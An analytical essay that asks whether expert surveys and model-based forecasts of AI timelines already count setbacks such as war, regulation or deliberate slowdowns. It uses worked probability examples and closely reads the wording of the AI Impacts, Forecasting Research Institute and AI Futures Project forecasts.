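# Setbacks already assumed in expert forecasts of AI timelines

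## What does it mean for an AI timeline forecast to include setbacks?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts when AI milestones will be reached, admitted that it had "previously not been very clear" whether its forecasts were of what will actually happen or of what would happen if AI development ran as fast as technically feasible. It chose the second for its forecasts from then on.

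An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, such as being able to do most economically valuable work as well as people do. Academics, forecasting platforms and AI companies have published many of these forecasts, and officials and investors use them to plan. A setback is an event or decision that makes the milestone arrive later than it otherwise would. For example, a war could cut off the supply of chips, a legislature could restrict the training of large models, or a company could pause its own work. Some forecasters include setbacks in their dates, some deliberately leave them out, and some have never decided whether to include them. Readers can't tell which from the published year alone, so anyone who adjusts it for, say, the risk of war may be counting that risk twice.

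### Reading the numbers

The basic quantity in a timeline forecast is the cumulative probability that the milestone will have arrived by a given date. This probability never falls as the date moves later, and it need not reach 100%, because the milestone may never arrive. The median is the date at which it reaches 50%. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarizes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution) as a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of 2052. Both figures come from the same curve, so someone who quotes "2052" and someone who quotes "15% by 2036" are reporting the same opinion.

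Many of these curves have a long right-hand tail. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August post with the admission, gives dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland gave a 10% chance of this by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% only by October 2070. His 10% date is about two and a half years before the median and his 90% date about four decades after it, even assuming the fastest technically feasible progress.

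When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, its median is later than the most likely year (the mode), and people often confuse the two. Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Everyday language adds to the confusion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He may have meant that those were the most likely years, or that such AI would more likely than not arrive by then.

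### Arrival of what?

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which quotes Amodei's remark, shows which milestone each person has in mind when giving a number. This is useful because the choice of milestone can move a date by more than any setback would. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of this 69-year gap comes from wording, since different framings of a single definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. The rest seems to come from a real difference between capability (what a system can do) and deployment (its release and use).

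Sarma and colleagues start with capability, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes next, and measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security come only later. The length of that delay is uncertain. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

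Whether a forecast includes setbacks depends on the milestone, and the answer for a capability date does not carry over to a deployment date, because a setback can delay one without delaying the other. A law against selling a system could put off wide use by years but leave the date the system first exists roughly unchanged, although the lost revenue might slow the next round of research. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog essay, treats regulation as a "very strong argument" for expecting a long gap between AGI and its spread through the economy. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a demanding milestone: AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, already deployed at scale, cheap robots included. A war that stopped most production of AI chips would delay that milestone much more than a laboratory's first expert-level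 system, which might run on chips the laboratory already owns.

### Where setbacks come from

Some setbacks are shocks from outside AI, such as a war, a pandemic or a depression. Others are deliberate slowdowns, such as a regulation, a treaty or a company's decision to pause. Still others are obstacles within AI research, as when training data run short, computing power (usually called "compute") grows more slowly than hoped, or a promising method stops working.

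Forecasts normally include obstacles within the research, such as failed methods and data shortages, because the forecaster is trying to judge how difficult the research is. Past trends also reflect these obstacles, since the field ran into dead ends and shortages throughout the period they cover. Even the AI Futures forecasters, who now assume the fastest feasible progress, include them. Lifland sets his dates later than his model's output to account for data bottlenecks and unknown flaws in the model. Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because of "unknown unknowns".

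Outside shocks and deliberate slowdowns are the setbacks that forecasts may not include. They depend on generals, voters, regulators and company boards, about whom AI researchers have no special knowledge, and a model that extrapolates compute and benchmark scores leaves them out unless somebody adds a term for them. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that leaving outside shocks out of a model is reasonable, but that forecasters should clearly flag the omission and, where the chance of a shock is significant, estimate it. That demand seems right, though the post's author had not really seen forecasters do this for AI.

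An explicitly stated assumption can also exclude too many setbacks. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes that current trends in investment, scaling and improvement will persist, and they list what could end them: a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. The first two are obstacles within the research itself. A timeline forecast based on the same assumption would exclude the possibility that the methods stop working, which is a much stronger assumption than peace and permissive laws.

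The line between these kinds of setback is not always clear. A chip shortage counts as an obstacle inside the research if it arises because factories take years to build, but as an outside shock if it arises because China has invaded Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production is located. It therefore helps to sort delays by their cause. Progress in AI can itself be a cause. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to become more likely if AGI comes near, because rival states and threatened workers will react to it. They also assign a 10% chance to delay caused by AI, and one of the routes they describe is an expensive superintelligence warning people to slow down. According to the Taiwan post, though, most AI forecasts that consider a war over the island treat it as a war about AI, when one could easily break out years earlier for unrelated reasons.

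### One forecaster, three dates

An unconditional forecast is about what will actually happen, so it weights every possible setback and lucky surprise by its probability. A no-setback forecast assumes that none of the setbacks on a stated list occurs. An arrival-conditional forecast gives a date for the milestone, assuming it is reached before some deadline, such as 2100.

The meaning of a no-setback forecast depends on which setbacks it excludes. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave its newest dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Read literally, that condition excludes a pause but still allows for delays caused by a war.

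The law of total probability ties the unconditional and the no-setback forecast together. In words: take the chance of arrival without a setback and weight it by the chance that no setback occurs, take the chance of arrival with a setback and weight it by the chance that one does occur, and add the two. In symbols, let A be arrival by the end of 2035 and S the occurrence, by the same date, of at least one setback on the list. Then

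P(A) = P(not S) × P(A | not S) + P(S) × P(A | S)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of arrival by 2035 at 60% without a setback and 20% with one, and thinks a setback has a 30% chance. The unconditional chance is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 42% + 6% = 48%.

The 20% is above zero because a setback may be too mild to matter, or may come after the milestone is reached. Leaving out that term and just multiplying 60% by 0.7 gives 42%, which is correct only if every setback on the list rules out arrival by 2035.

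Dividing the unconditional probability by the no-setback probability gives the discount factor, k. In the example k = 48/60 = 0.8, so setbacks take away a fifth of the no-setback probability. Writing s for the chance of a setback, p for the chance of arrival without one and q for the chance of arrival with one, the general formula is

k = 1 − s × (1 − q/p).

The discount thus depends on both how likely setbacks are and how much damage they do, and neither can be inferred from k alone. A 20% chance of a setback that makes arrival by 2035 impossible also gives k = 0.8.

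To get dates from this, the forecaster has to fill in other years. The forecaster and the figures below are invented, and S still means a setback that begins before the end of 2035. Setbacks that begin later affect both of the middle columns.

| Arrival by the end of | Without a setback | With a setback | Unconditional | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 50% | 10% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 2034 | 57% | 17% | 45% | 0.79 |
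| 2035 | 60% | 20% | 48% | 0.80 |
| 2036 | 62% | 22% | 50% | 0.81 |
| 2100 | 93% | 83% | 90% | 0.97 |

If nothing on the list goes wrong, this person's answer for when AI will reach the milestone is 2032, the year the no-setback column reaches 50%. Without that condition, their answer is 2036. If we assume only that AI reaches the milestone by 2100, their answer is 2034, because the 45% probability of reaching it by then is half of the 90% probability of reaching it by 2100. All three answers come from one set of beliefs, but they could look like a disagreement if they were reported as the views of three experts.

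The k column also shows that a discount factor applies only to the date it was calculated for. Most setbacks delay the milestone without preventing it, so k is closer to 1 for later deadlines. A forecaster who calculated 0.8 for 2035 and then applied it to 2100 would cut the 2100 probability from 93% to about 74%, when the correct figure is 90%.

An arrival-conditional forecast still includes most setbacks, because the milestone can arrive despite a war or pause that delays it by five or ten years. In the example, 30% of all worlds contain a setback, as do about 28% of the worlds in which the milestone arrives by 2100 (0.3 × 83% divided by 90%). A near deadline excludes many more setbacks. Only 12.5% of the worlds in which the milestone arrives by 2035 contain one.

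Published forecasts often switch within a few lines between allowing for setbacks and assuming none. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, from November 2026, the blogger thezvi gives a probability somewhat under 50% for an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027, and states no condition. In the next sentence he says he would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down", and some paragraphs later he adds that collective action to slow AI would make "these timelines" longer. The 2028 forecast clearly assumes no deliberate slowdown. The 2027 figure may or may not assume the same, so a reader can't tell whether to discount it for the chance of a pause.

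Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are much more explicit about setbacks, which they include as separate steps in their forecast. They give a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation, 90% by AI-caused delay, 70% by war, 90% by pandemics and 95% by depressions, which multiply to about 38%. By "derailment" they mean a setback bad enough to push the milestone past 2043. For depressions, they start from a roughly 10% chance of a depression within twenty years and halve it because they think only half of depressions would delay AGI that long. Under this definition of derailment, q is zero and k is the chance that no derailment occurs.

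Even so, 38% is probably too low to serve as their k. Each of their steps is conditional on the ones before it, so 38% is the chance of avoiding derailment in a world where the algorithms, cheap computation, robots and factories have all worked out, and they think war and regulation are likelier in that world than in others. The formula needs the chance of avoiding derailment across all worlds, including those where the technology disappoints and nobody goes to war over it. Using 38% would treat the odds of war in a world close to AGI as the odds of war in general. They concede in a footnote that some steps might make more sense in another order, such as estimating the odds of scaling up chip production given that no derailment occurs. Either order works if the probabilities are conditioned consistently.

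## Do expert surveys and forecasting panels include setbacks?

Some expert surveys and forecasting panels include setbacks, and others don't. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, has collected both kinds of forecast in a single survey. It told some respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, and asked others a very similar question without that assumption. The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey is the difference between these two sets of answers.

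Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote down a probability for each setback they considered. Most survey respondents give only years and percentages, so the wording of the question is the best evidence of what they were considering. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of the AI Impacts questions and the 2023 results. The newest dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a late online copy of their results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people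 with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments).

| Question | What respondents had to assume | Kind of forecast | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: machines better at every task | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | No-setback, for large disruptions to science | Portfolio: 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts: machines better at every occupation | Nothing about disruption | Unconditional | Portfolio: 50% by 2098 |
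| AI Impacts: 39 single tasks | A leading lab wants to do the task | Unconditional, apart from the lab's own choice | Grace and colleagues: most at even odds within ten years of 2023 |
| Müller and Bostrom: high-level machine intelligence | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | No-setback, for large disruptions to science | 50% by 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: will AGI exist before 2100? | Nothing about disruption | Unconditional | 80% |
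| Forecasting Research Institute: in what year? | AGI exists before 2100 | Arrival-conditional | 2050 |

### What the clause excludes

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A ban on selling such machines would therefore not by itself delay either milestone.

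Only the HLMI question comes with an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A nuclear war would clearly be such a disruption. A shortage of AI chips after an invasion of Taiwan is harder to classify, because most of science doesn't depend on those chips. A treaty that paused the training of large models is harder still, because it would leave physics and medicine alone, and a researcher who thinks AI is moving too fast might not call it "negative". In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, the same share as preferred a faster pace.

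The HLMI date assumes that a few vaguely defined setbacks won't happen. It excludes catastrophes that would halt science generally, but it may still allow for a pause in AI, depending on how each respondent interpreted the wording.

Each of the 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that passes for a hit artist's, counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. This condition excludes delays caused by a lab's reluctance to build the system. Earlier setbacks still count, because a lab that had stopped its research for five years could do less in the following year.

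### Can the clause explain a 69-year gap?

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. These dates, usually called medians, are the medians of the averaged curves and can differ from the date the middle respondent would give.

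In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the FAOL date was more than sixty years later than the HLMI date. This is odd because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, and they offer several possible causes:

- If the two terms refer to the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when the same thing has a different description.
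- The terms may not refer to the same event, because the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable.
- Respondents may expect a major disruption to science, which the clause removes from the HLMI answers only.
- FAOL respondents had just considered four particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named another that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking through examples may have shifted their expectations.
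- Some respondents may have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have answered about the adoption of AI despite the instruction.

AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar views. But the questions differ in the clause, the definition and the preceding questions, so the results don't show how much each difference affects the answers. To isolate the effect of the clause, AI Impacts would have to ask one random group the HLMI question with the clause and another the same question without it. It already varies other wording this way.

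Even without that experiment, a rough calculation suggests that the clause can't be the main cause. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event and only the clause separates the two sets of answers, the discount factor k for any year is the FAOL probability divided by the HLMI probability. The published FAOL results are 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a constant chance of about 0.74% a year fits both almost exactly. At that rate, the chance of FAOL is about 3% by 2027 and 16% by 2047, compared with 10% and 50% for HLMI, so k would be about 0.3 in both years.

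For setbacks to explain a discount this large, respondents would need to have seen about a 70% chance of a major disruption within four years of the survey, even if every such disruption ruled out arrival by the date in question. Hardly any AI researchers can have believed that in 2023. If setbacks explained the gap, k should start close to 1, because four years leaves little time for a war or depression. The true FAOL curve may differ from the one assumed here, but the objection depends little on its shape. For k to be 0.9 in 2027, the FAOL probability would have to be 9% by 2027 and then rise by only one percentage point over the following decade.

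The clause might still bring the HLMI date forward by a smaller amount, such as five years, or have no effect if respondents skimmed past it. A five-year shift would be easy to miss because the answers are so sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and the other half for the years by which HLMI would reach fixed probabilities. The first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17, although both groups were given the same definition and clause.

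The FAOL date is also weak because it depends on the curve fitted to respondents' answers. Respondents who received fixed years usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their answers stopped at about 2073 and the curve supplied the rest. A gamma curve also always rises to 100% eventually. Although the FAOL question is worded unconditionally, the method therefore turns any belief that the milestone may never arrive into a late date. It would be a mistake to treat 2116 as the HLMI date with setbacks added.

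### The same clause in other surveys

In the December 2024 survey, the dates moved to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. *Portfolio* reports that the reason for the size of this 56-year gap is still unclear, though different definitions and wording may account for part of it. The survey questions probably still included the clause, since Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group has used almost identical questions every year, apart from minor edits to the task descriptions and some additions. But *Portfolio* doesn't mention the clause, so there is some doubt about what the 2042 date assumes.

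Published summaries often omit the condition. The 2023 paper keeps it in its abstract, which gives the 2047 date "if science continues undisrupted". Sarma and colleagues give 2047 as a plain median estimate, and Portfolio does much the same with 2042. Summaries also tend to leave out the later FAOL answers. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported a combined date of 2059 for HLMI and called it biased because it left out the FAOL answers, which had been much later in 2016. People therefore usually quote the date that depends on the condition, and readers who don't know about the condition will take that date for an unconditional forecast.

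Müller and Bostrom used this wording before AI Impacts did. They asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and then to give the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. An earlier survey that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2011 used a narrower condition, that no global catastrophe would halt progress. Under the 2011 wording, respondents could allow for a regional war that set chip production back several years, but the later wording arguably excludes it.

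For each probability, Müller and Bostrom also let respondents select any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never", an option the AI Impacts method lacks. Across all groups, the median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The mean for the 50% level was 2081 because a few very distant years raised it. That mean excludes respondents who ticked "never", since their answer can't be averaged with years. Ticking "never" for the 50% level meant that the respondent thought HLMI would never become more likely than not, even if science continued undisturbed.

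### An 80% chance and the year 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

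The wording excludes no wars, pauses or regulations, so the 80% is an unconditional probability. It also covers more kinds of setback than the AI Impacts questions do. The panel's AGI has to be commercially available, has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A government that kept such a system off the market would delay this milestone but leave HLMI untouched. So would panelists who took years to be convinced. (A footnote in the same article describes a higher bar, "top human performance" on most non-physical work, but the Forecasting Research Institute attaches the 80% and 2050 figures to the 90th-percentile version.)

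The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing that AGI exists before 2100. It excludes every world where that doesn't happen, whether because the research proves too hard or because a permanent ban or a collapse of civilization prevents AGI.

Someone who held both of the experts' median views would have only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because the 50% applies within the 80% of worlds where AGI arrives in time:

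0.8 × 50% = 40%.

By the same multiplication, this person gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. Their unconditional median is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. A straight line between the published points for 2050 and 2065 puts this in about 2057 or 2058, roughly seven years after the headline date. Later points on the curve move further. This person's unconditional probability reaches 75% only when the conditional probability is about 94%, which happens well after 2065.

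No single expert may have given both of the answers used in this calculation. They are medians from separate questions, and an expert who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other. The invented panel below has the same medians, 80% and 2050.

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | Median year, if so | Chance by 2050, if so | Unconditional chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
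| A | 80% | 2070 | 20% | 16% |
| B | 50% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |
| C | 95% | 2035 | 80% | 76% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% again, but no one on this panel holds that view. The median of their unconditional probabilities is 25%, and with other panelists it could as easily be above 40%. Experts on the real panel disagree enough for this to matter. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts. The safe procedure is to multiply each panelist's own two answers first and then take the median. Until someone does that with the panel's data, 40% by 2050 is a reasonable approximation to the experts' unconditional view, but it isn't a survey result.

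### Questions that need no conversion

The panel also answered a question that avoids the problem. Experts forecast how large AI's impact on society will be in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by importance. On average, they put 35% on AI being comparable to a technology of the century such as electricity (level 8), 24% on level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% on level 10, the level of the rise of humans. The other 30% went to lower levels. A world in which war or regulation had held AI back until 2040 would still fall somewhere on the scale, so the 70% chance of at least level 8 does not depend on assuming that AI arrives. However, the forecast covers only one year and gives no date for AGI.

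Metaculus, a public forecasting site, does ask for a date. Its users forecast when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced the first general AI system, and they are not told to set aside wars or pauses. They each give a single probability distribution, part of which can lie beyond the last date on the scale. If forecasters put their doubts about arrival there, the community median is unconditional in form and doesn't need the multiplication that the panel's two answers require. The date they forecast can still be later than the date the capability is reached, because a company could build such a system and keep it secret before announcing it.

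## Do forecasts built from models include setbacks?

Forecasts built from models usually include some setbacks and leave out others. A model includes the slowdowns its builders wrote into it and the effects of anything that slowed AI during the period its data covers. Forecasters then often adjust the model's date by hand, and the adjustment may or may not account for wars and regulation. The AI Futures Project has published both modeled and adjusted dates since April 2025, and its record shows that it can be hard to tell what an adjustment accounts for.

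### Two kinds of forecast in one table

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder" for its own use. This is an AI that would do the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. With 5% of its compute budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers.

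The first model, called the time-horizon model, extends a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The trend comes from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The second, the benchmarks-and-gaps model, starts from the date when AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for each difference between those tasks and real work at an AI company, such as much larger codebases and the lack of automatic feedback.

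Lifland and Jurkovic assume no large-scale catastrophes (such as a solar flare, a pandemic or nuclear war), no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no significant supply chain disruptions. They then introduce an "all-things-considered" forecast, which combines the two models with "other possible influences such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own numbers for the benchmarks-and-gaps model and their own all-things-considered date. The table gives the medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

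| April 2025 forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The forecasters' own explanations don't support treating the difference between the model rows and the bottom row as the delay they expected from setbacks. Read literally, the model rows are no-setback forecasts and the bottom row is unconditional, which would mean Lifland expected setbacks to add about two years and the others expected about one.

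### What the adjustments were for

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz gives FutureSearch's median dates for superhuman coders as January 2032 within the model and November 2033 all things considered. He calls this a shift of about a year, although the dates are 22 months apart. His main reasons are that governments might intervene, a geopolitical crisis such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might occur, and AI companies might stumble or not fully prioritize building superhuman coders. Government intervention and an invasion are clearly setbacks, but a company's choice to prioritize other work is harder to classify, since nothing has gone wrong. Schwarz doesn't divide the shift among these reasons, so war and regulation may account for well under 22 months of it.

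Setbacks also don't explain why FutureSearch's dates are so much later than Lifland's. Under the same no-setback assumption, Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps median is December 2028 and FutureSearch's is January 2032. Schwarz says they disagreed most about how long AI would take to learn to work without external feedback, which FutureSearch put at 18.3 months and the AI Futures forecasters at about 4.5. Someone who compared Lifland's model date of 2028 with FutureSearch's final date of 2033 could wrongly attribute all five years to expected setbacks, when part of the gap comes from a disagreement about coding.

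Lifland's own adjustment had even less to do with setbacks. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from January 2026, he says he chose 2030 because he "placed some weight on the model being confused, a poor framework, missing factors, etc." He also gave some weight to other methods, which mostly gave later dates. "Missing factors" could cover a war, but he doesn't mention one. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also criticizes the group's all-things-considered forecasts for not mentioning the possibility of a conflict.

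He was right to distrust the model. In May 2025, prompted by a critic, he corrected several parts of it, including its treatment of diminishing returns to software research. The changes moved his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030, roughly where his April all-things-considered date already was. Anyone who had taken the April gap for an allowance for geopolitics would have had to conclude that the allowance had almost vanished within a month. What had happened was that Lifland had found some of the errors he was allowing for. (By July he had moved his median for AGI two years later as well, partly because of these corrections.)

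Jurkovic's forecasts support the same conclusion. The upper end of his 80% interval is 2044 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model but 2040 in his all-things-considered forecast. Adding setbacks can't make the upper end earlier, so the most likely explanation is that he also gave weight to the time-horizon model, where his upper end is 2033.

Forecasters made similar adjustments to the results of a newer model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025). Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown errors in the model and possible data bottlenecks. Kokotajlo, who ran the same model with his own parameters, kept his median but widened his distribution in both directions. If these adjustments measured setbacks, Lifland would expect about a year and a half of delay and Kokotajlo none.

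In January 2026, Lifland's final median for a later milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, was a year and a half *earlier* than the model's. He thought the model progressed too slowly after the Automated Coder because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. An adjustment like this is the sum of corrections in both directions, so a forecaster could add two years for wars and regulation, subtract two for something the model had missed, and publish the model's date unchanged.

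### The August 2026 clarification

The January 2026 post defines the all-things-considered forecasts as "our forecasts for what will happen in the world", which clearly describes unconditional forecasts. Seven months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that their supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but that in practice they "hadn't thought much about this and some of us were explicitly assuming the opposite". They didn't say which of them had made which assumption.

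They assumed progress as fast as is technically feasible because they thought this was more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. The table shows how I would read their dates, and FutureSearch's, with this in mind.

| Forecast | What the forecasters wrote about setbacks | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, model dates | No catastrophe, slowdown or supply chain disruption | No-setback, apart from slowdowns built into the model |
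| April 2025, all things considered | Takes in geopolitics and macroeconomics | Unconditional for FutureSearch, unclear for Lifland and Jurkovic |
| January 2026, all things considered | "What will happen in the world" | Unclear |
| August 2026 | As fast as is technically feasible | No-setback |

The change also makes the group's forecasts harder to compare over time. In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the forecasters described their timelines as slightly shorter again. If any of the April dates included an allowance for slowdowns, removing it would have made the August dates earlier even without any news about AI. The August shift was small enough that this could explain some of it, but the published figures don't let anyone check.

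The new condition is also vaguer than the old one. Lifland and Jurkovic had listed pandemics, nuclear war and supply chain disruptions, whereas the August post gives one example, government intervention to slow down AI. If a war destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, readers could disagree about whether the condition had failed, because AI would be advancing more slowly than it could have without the war, but perhaps as fast as was technically feasible with the remaining chips. Taken literally, the condition also excludes things that few people would call setbacks, such as companies having other priorities, which FutureSearch worried might happen.

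After the clarification, the forecasters edited their supplementary materials to match it. Someone reading the edited versions could easily assume that the forecasts published before August 2026 included the same condition. Anyone who wants to quote the original text will need an older copy.

Two copies of Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast, one from October 2025 and one from late August 2026, have the same opening assumptions and the same sentence about geopolitics and macroeconomics, so the tension between the two passages doesn't come from the later editing. Smaller things did change. The 2026 copy has a note that the upper end of Lifland's all-things-considered interval went from 2050 to "after 2050" four days after publication. The October 2025 copy has the new figure but no note about the change, so even an old copy may not be the first version.

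### Slowdowns inside a "no slowdown" model

Forecasts built from models also include some setbacks. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland and Jurkovic halve the growth rate of compute from 2029, because they doubt that companies can keep increasing their spending so quickly unless a superhuman coder has arrived by then. They also expect the number of human researchers to grow more slowly from about 2028, and represent this by halving the part of progress that comes from people. They assume no catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic, and no deliberate slowdown.

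The hiring slowdown matters less when AI is already doing much of the research. Let r be the pace of software progress as a multiple of what people would achieve unaided. After the slowdown, the pace becomes

√(0.5r × (r − 0.5)).

This is the geometric mean of two extremes. In one, AI multiplies human work, so halving the human contribution halves the pace. In the other, AI adds to human work, so the pace falls by only half a unit. If AI contributes nothing, r is 1 and the pace falls to 0.5. If AI has doubled the pace, r is 2 and the pace falls to about 1.22, a loss of 39% rather than 50%.

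Lifland and Jurkovic assume that compute and software each supplied half of AI progress in 2024. Under that assumption, if AI doesn't speed up research, the two slowdowns together stretch two years of remaining work to four. If AI doubles the pace of software research, they stretch the same work from 16 months to about 28. A forecast that includes delays this long isn't a pure no-setback forecast, whatever it assumes at the start.

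Slowdowns in hiring and compute growth delay the later dates in a forecast like this more than the earlier ones, because runs of the model where the superhuman coder appears in 2027 end before growth slows. When Lifland revised the growth schedules in May 2025, the new hiring schedule added four months to his benchmarks-and-gaps median and the new compute schedule added two. Neither changed the median of the time-horizon model, presumably because about half of its runs had finished by the time growth slowed.

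The December 2025 model includes more of a slowdown than the time-horizon model from April. AI Futures Project expected limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy to slow the growth of compute and staff, and estimated that this delayed the superhuman coder by about one year relative to the April model. The total shift between the two models was up to five years, and most of it came from other changes, mainly a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives.

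Partial inclusion can be written as a number. The inclusion share, λ, is the fraction of the full discount for setbacks that a forecast already contains. If p is the no-setback probability of arrival by some date, u the unconditional probability and f the published one, then

λ = (p − f) / (p − u).

The hypothetical forecaster from earlier gave a 60% chance of arrival by 2035 without setbacks and 48% unconditionally, so setbacks lowered the forecast by 12 percentage points. A model that allowed for an investment slowdown but no other setback might give 57%. That forecast would already include 3 of the 12 points, so λ, the share already included, would be 0.25. λ is 0 for a forecast that assumes no setbacks and 1 for a fully unconditional one.

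Of these numbers, people normally publish only f for a real model. Lifland and Jurkovic released the code for their simulation, so anyone can switch off the compute and hiring slowdowns and see how far the probabilities rise. That gives an estimate of p, but estimating u requires somebody to judge how likely wars, pandemics and pauses are and how much delay they would cause.

### What a fitted trend carries forward

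Setbacks also enter a model through its data. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every six months when nothing interferes, but a crisis stops all progress for one year of a six-year period. The measure doubles ten times in 72 months, so the fitted doubling time is 7.2 months. A forecaster who needs five more doublings will predict 36 months instead of 30. The extra six months allow for setbacks, even though the forecaster never considered any.

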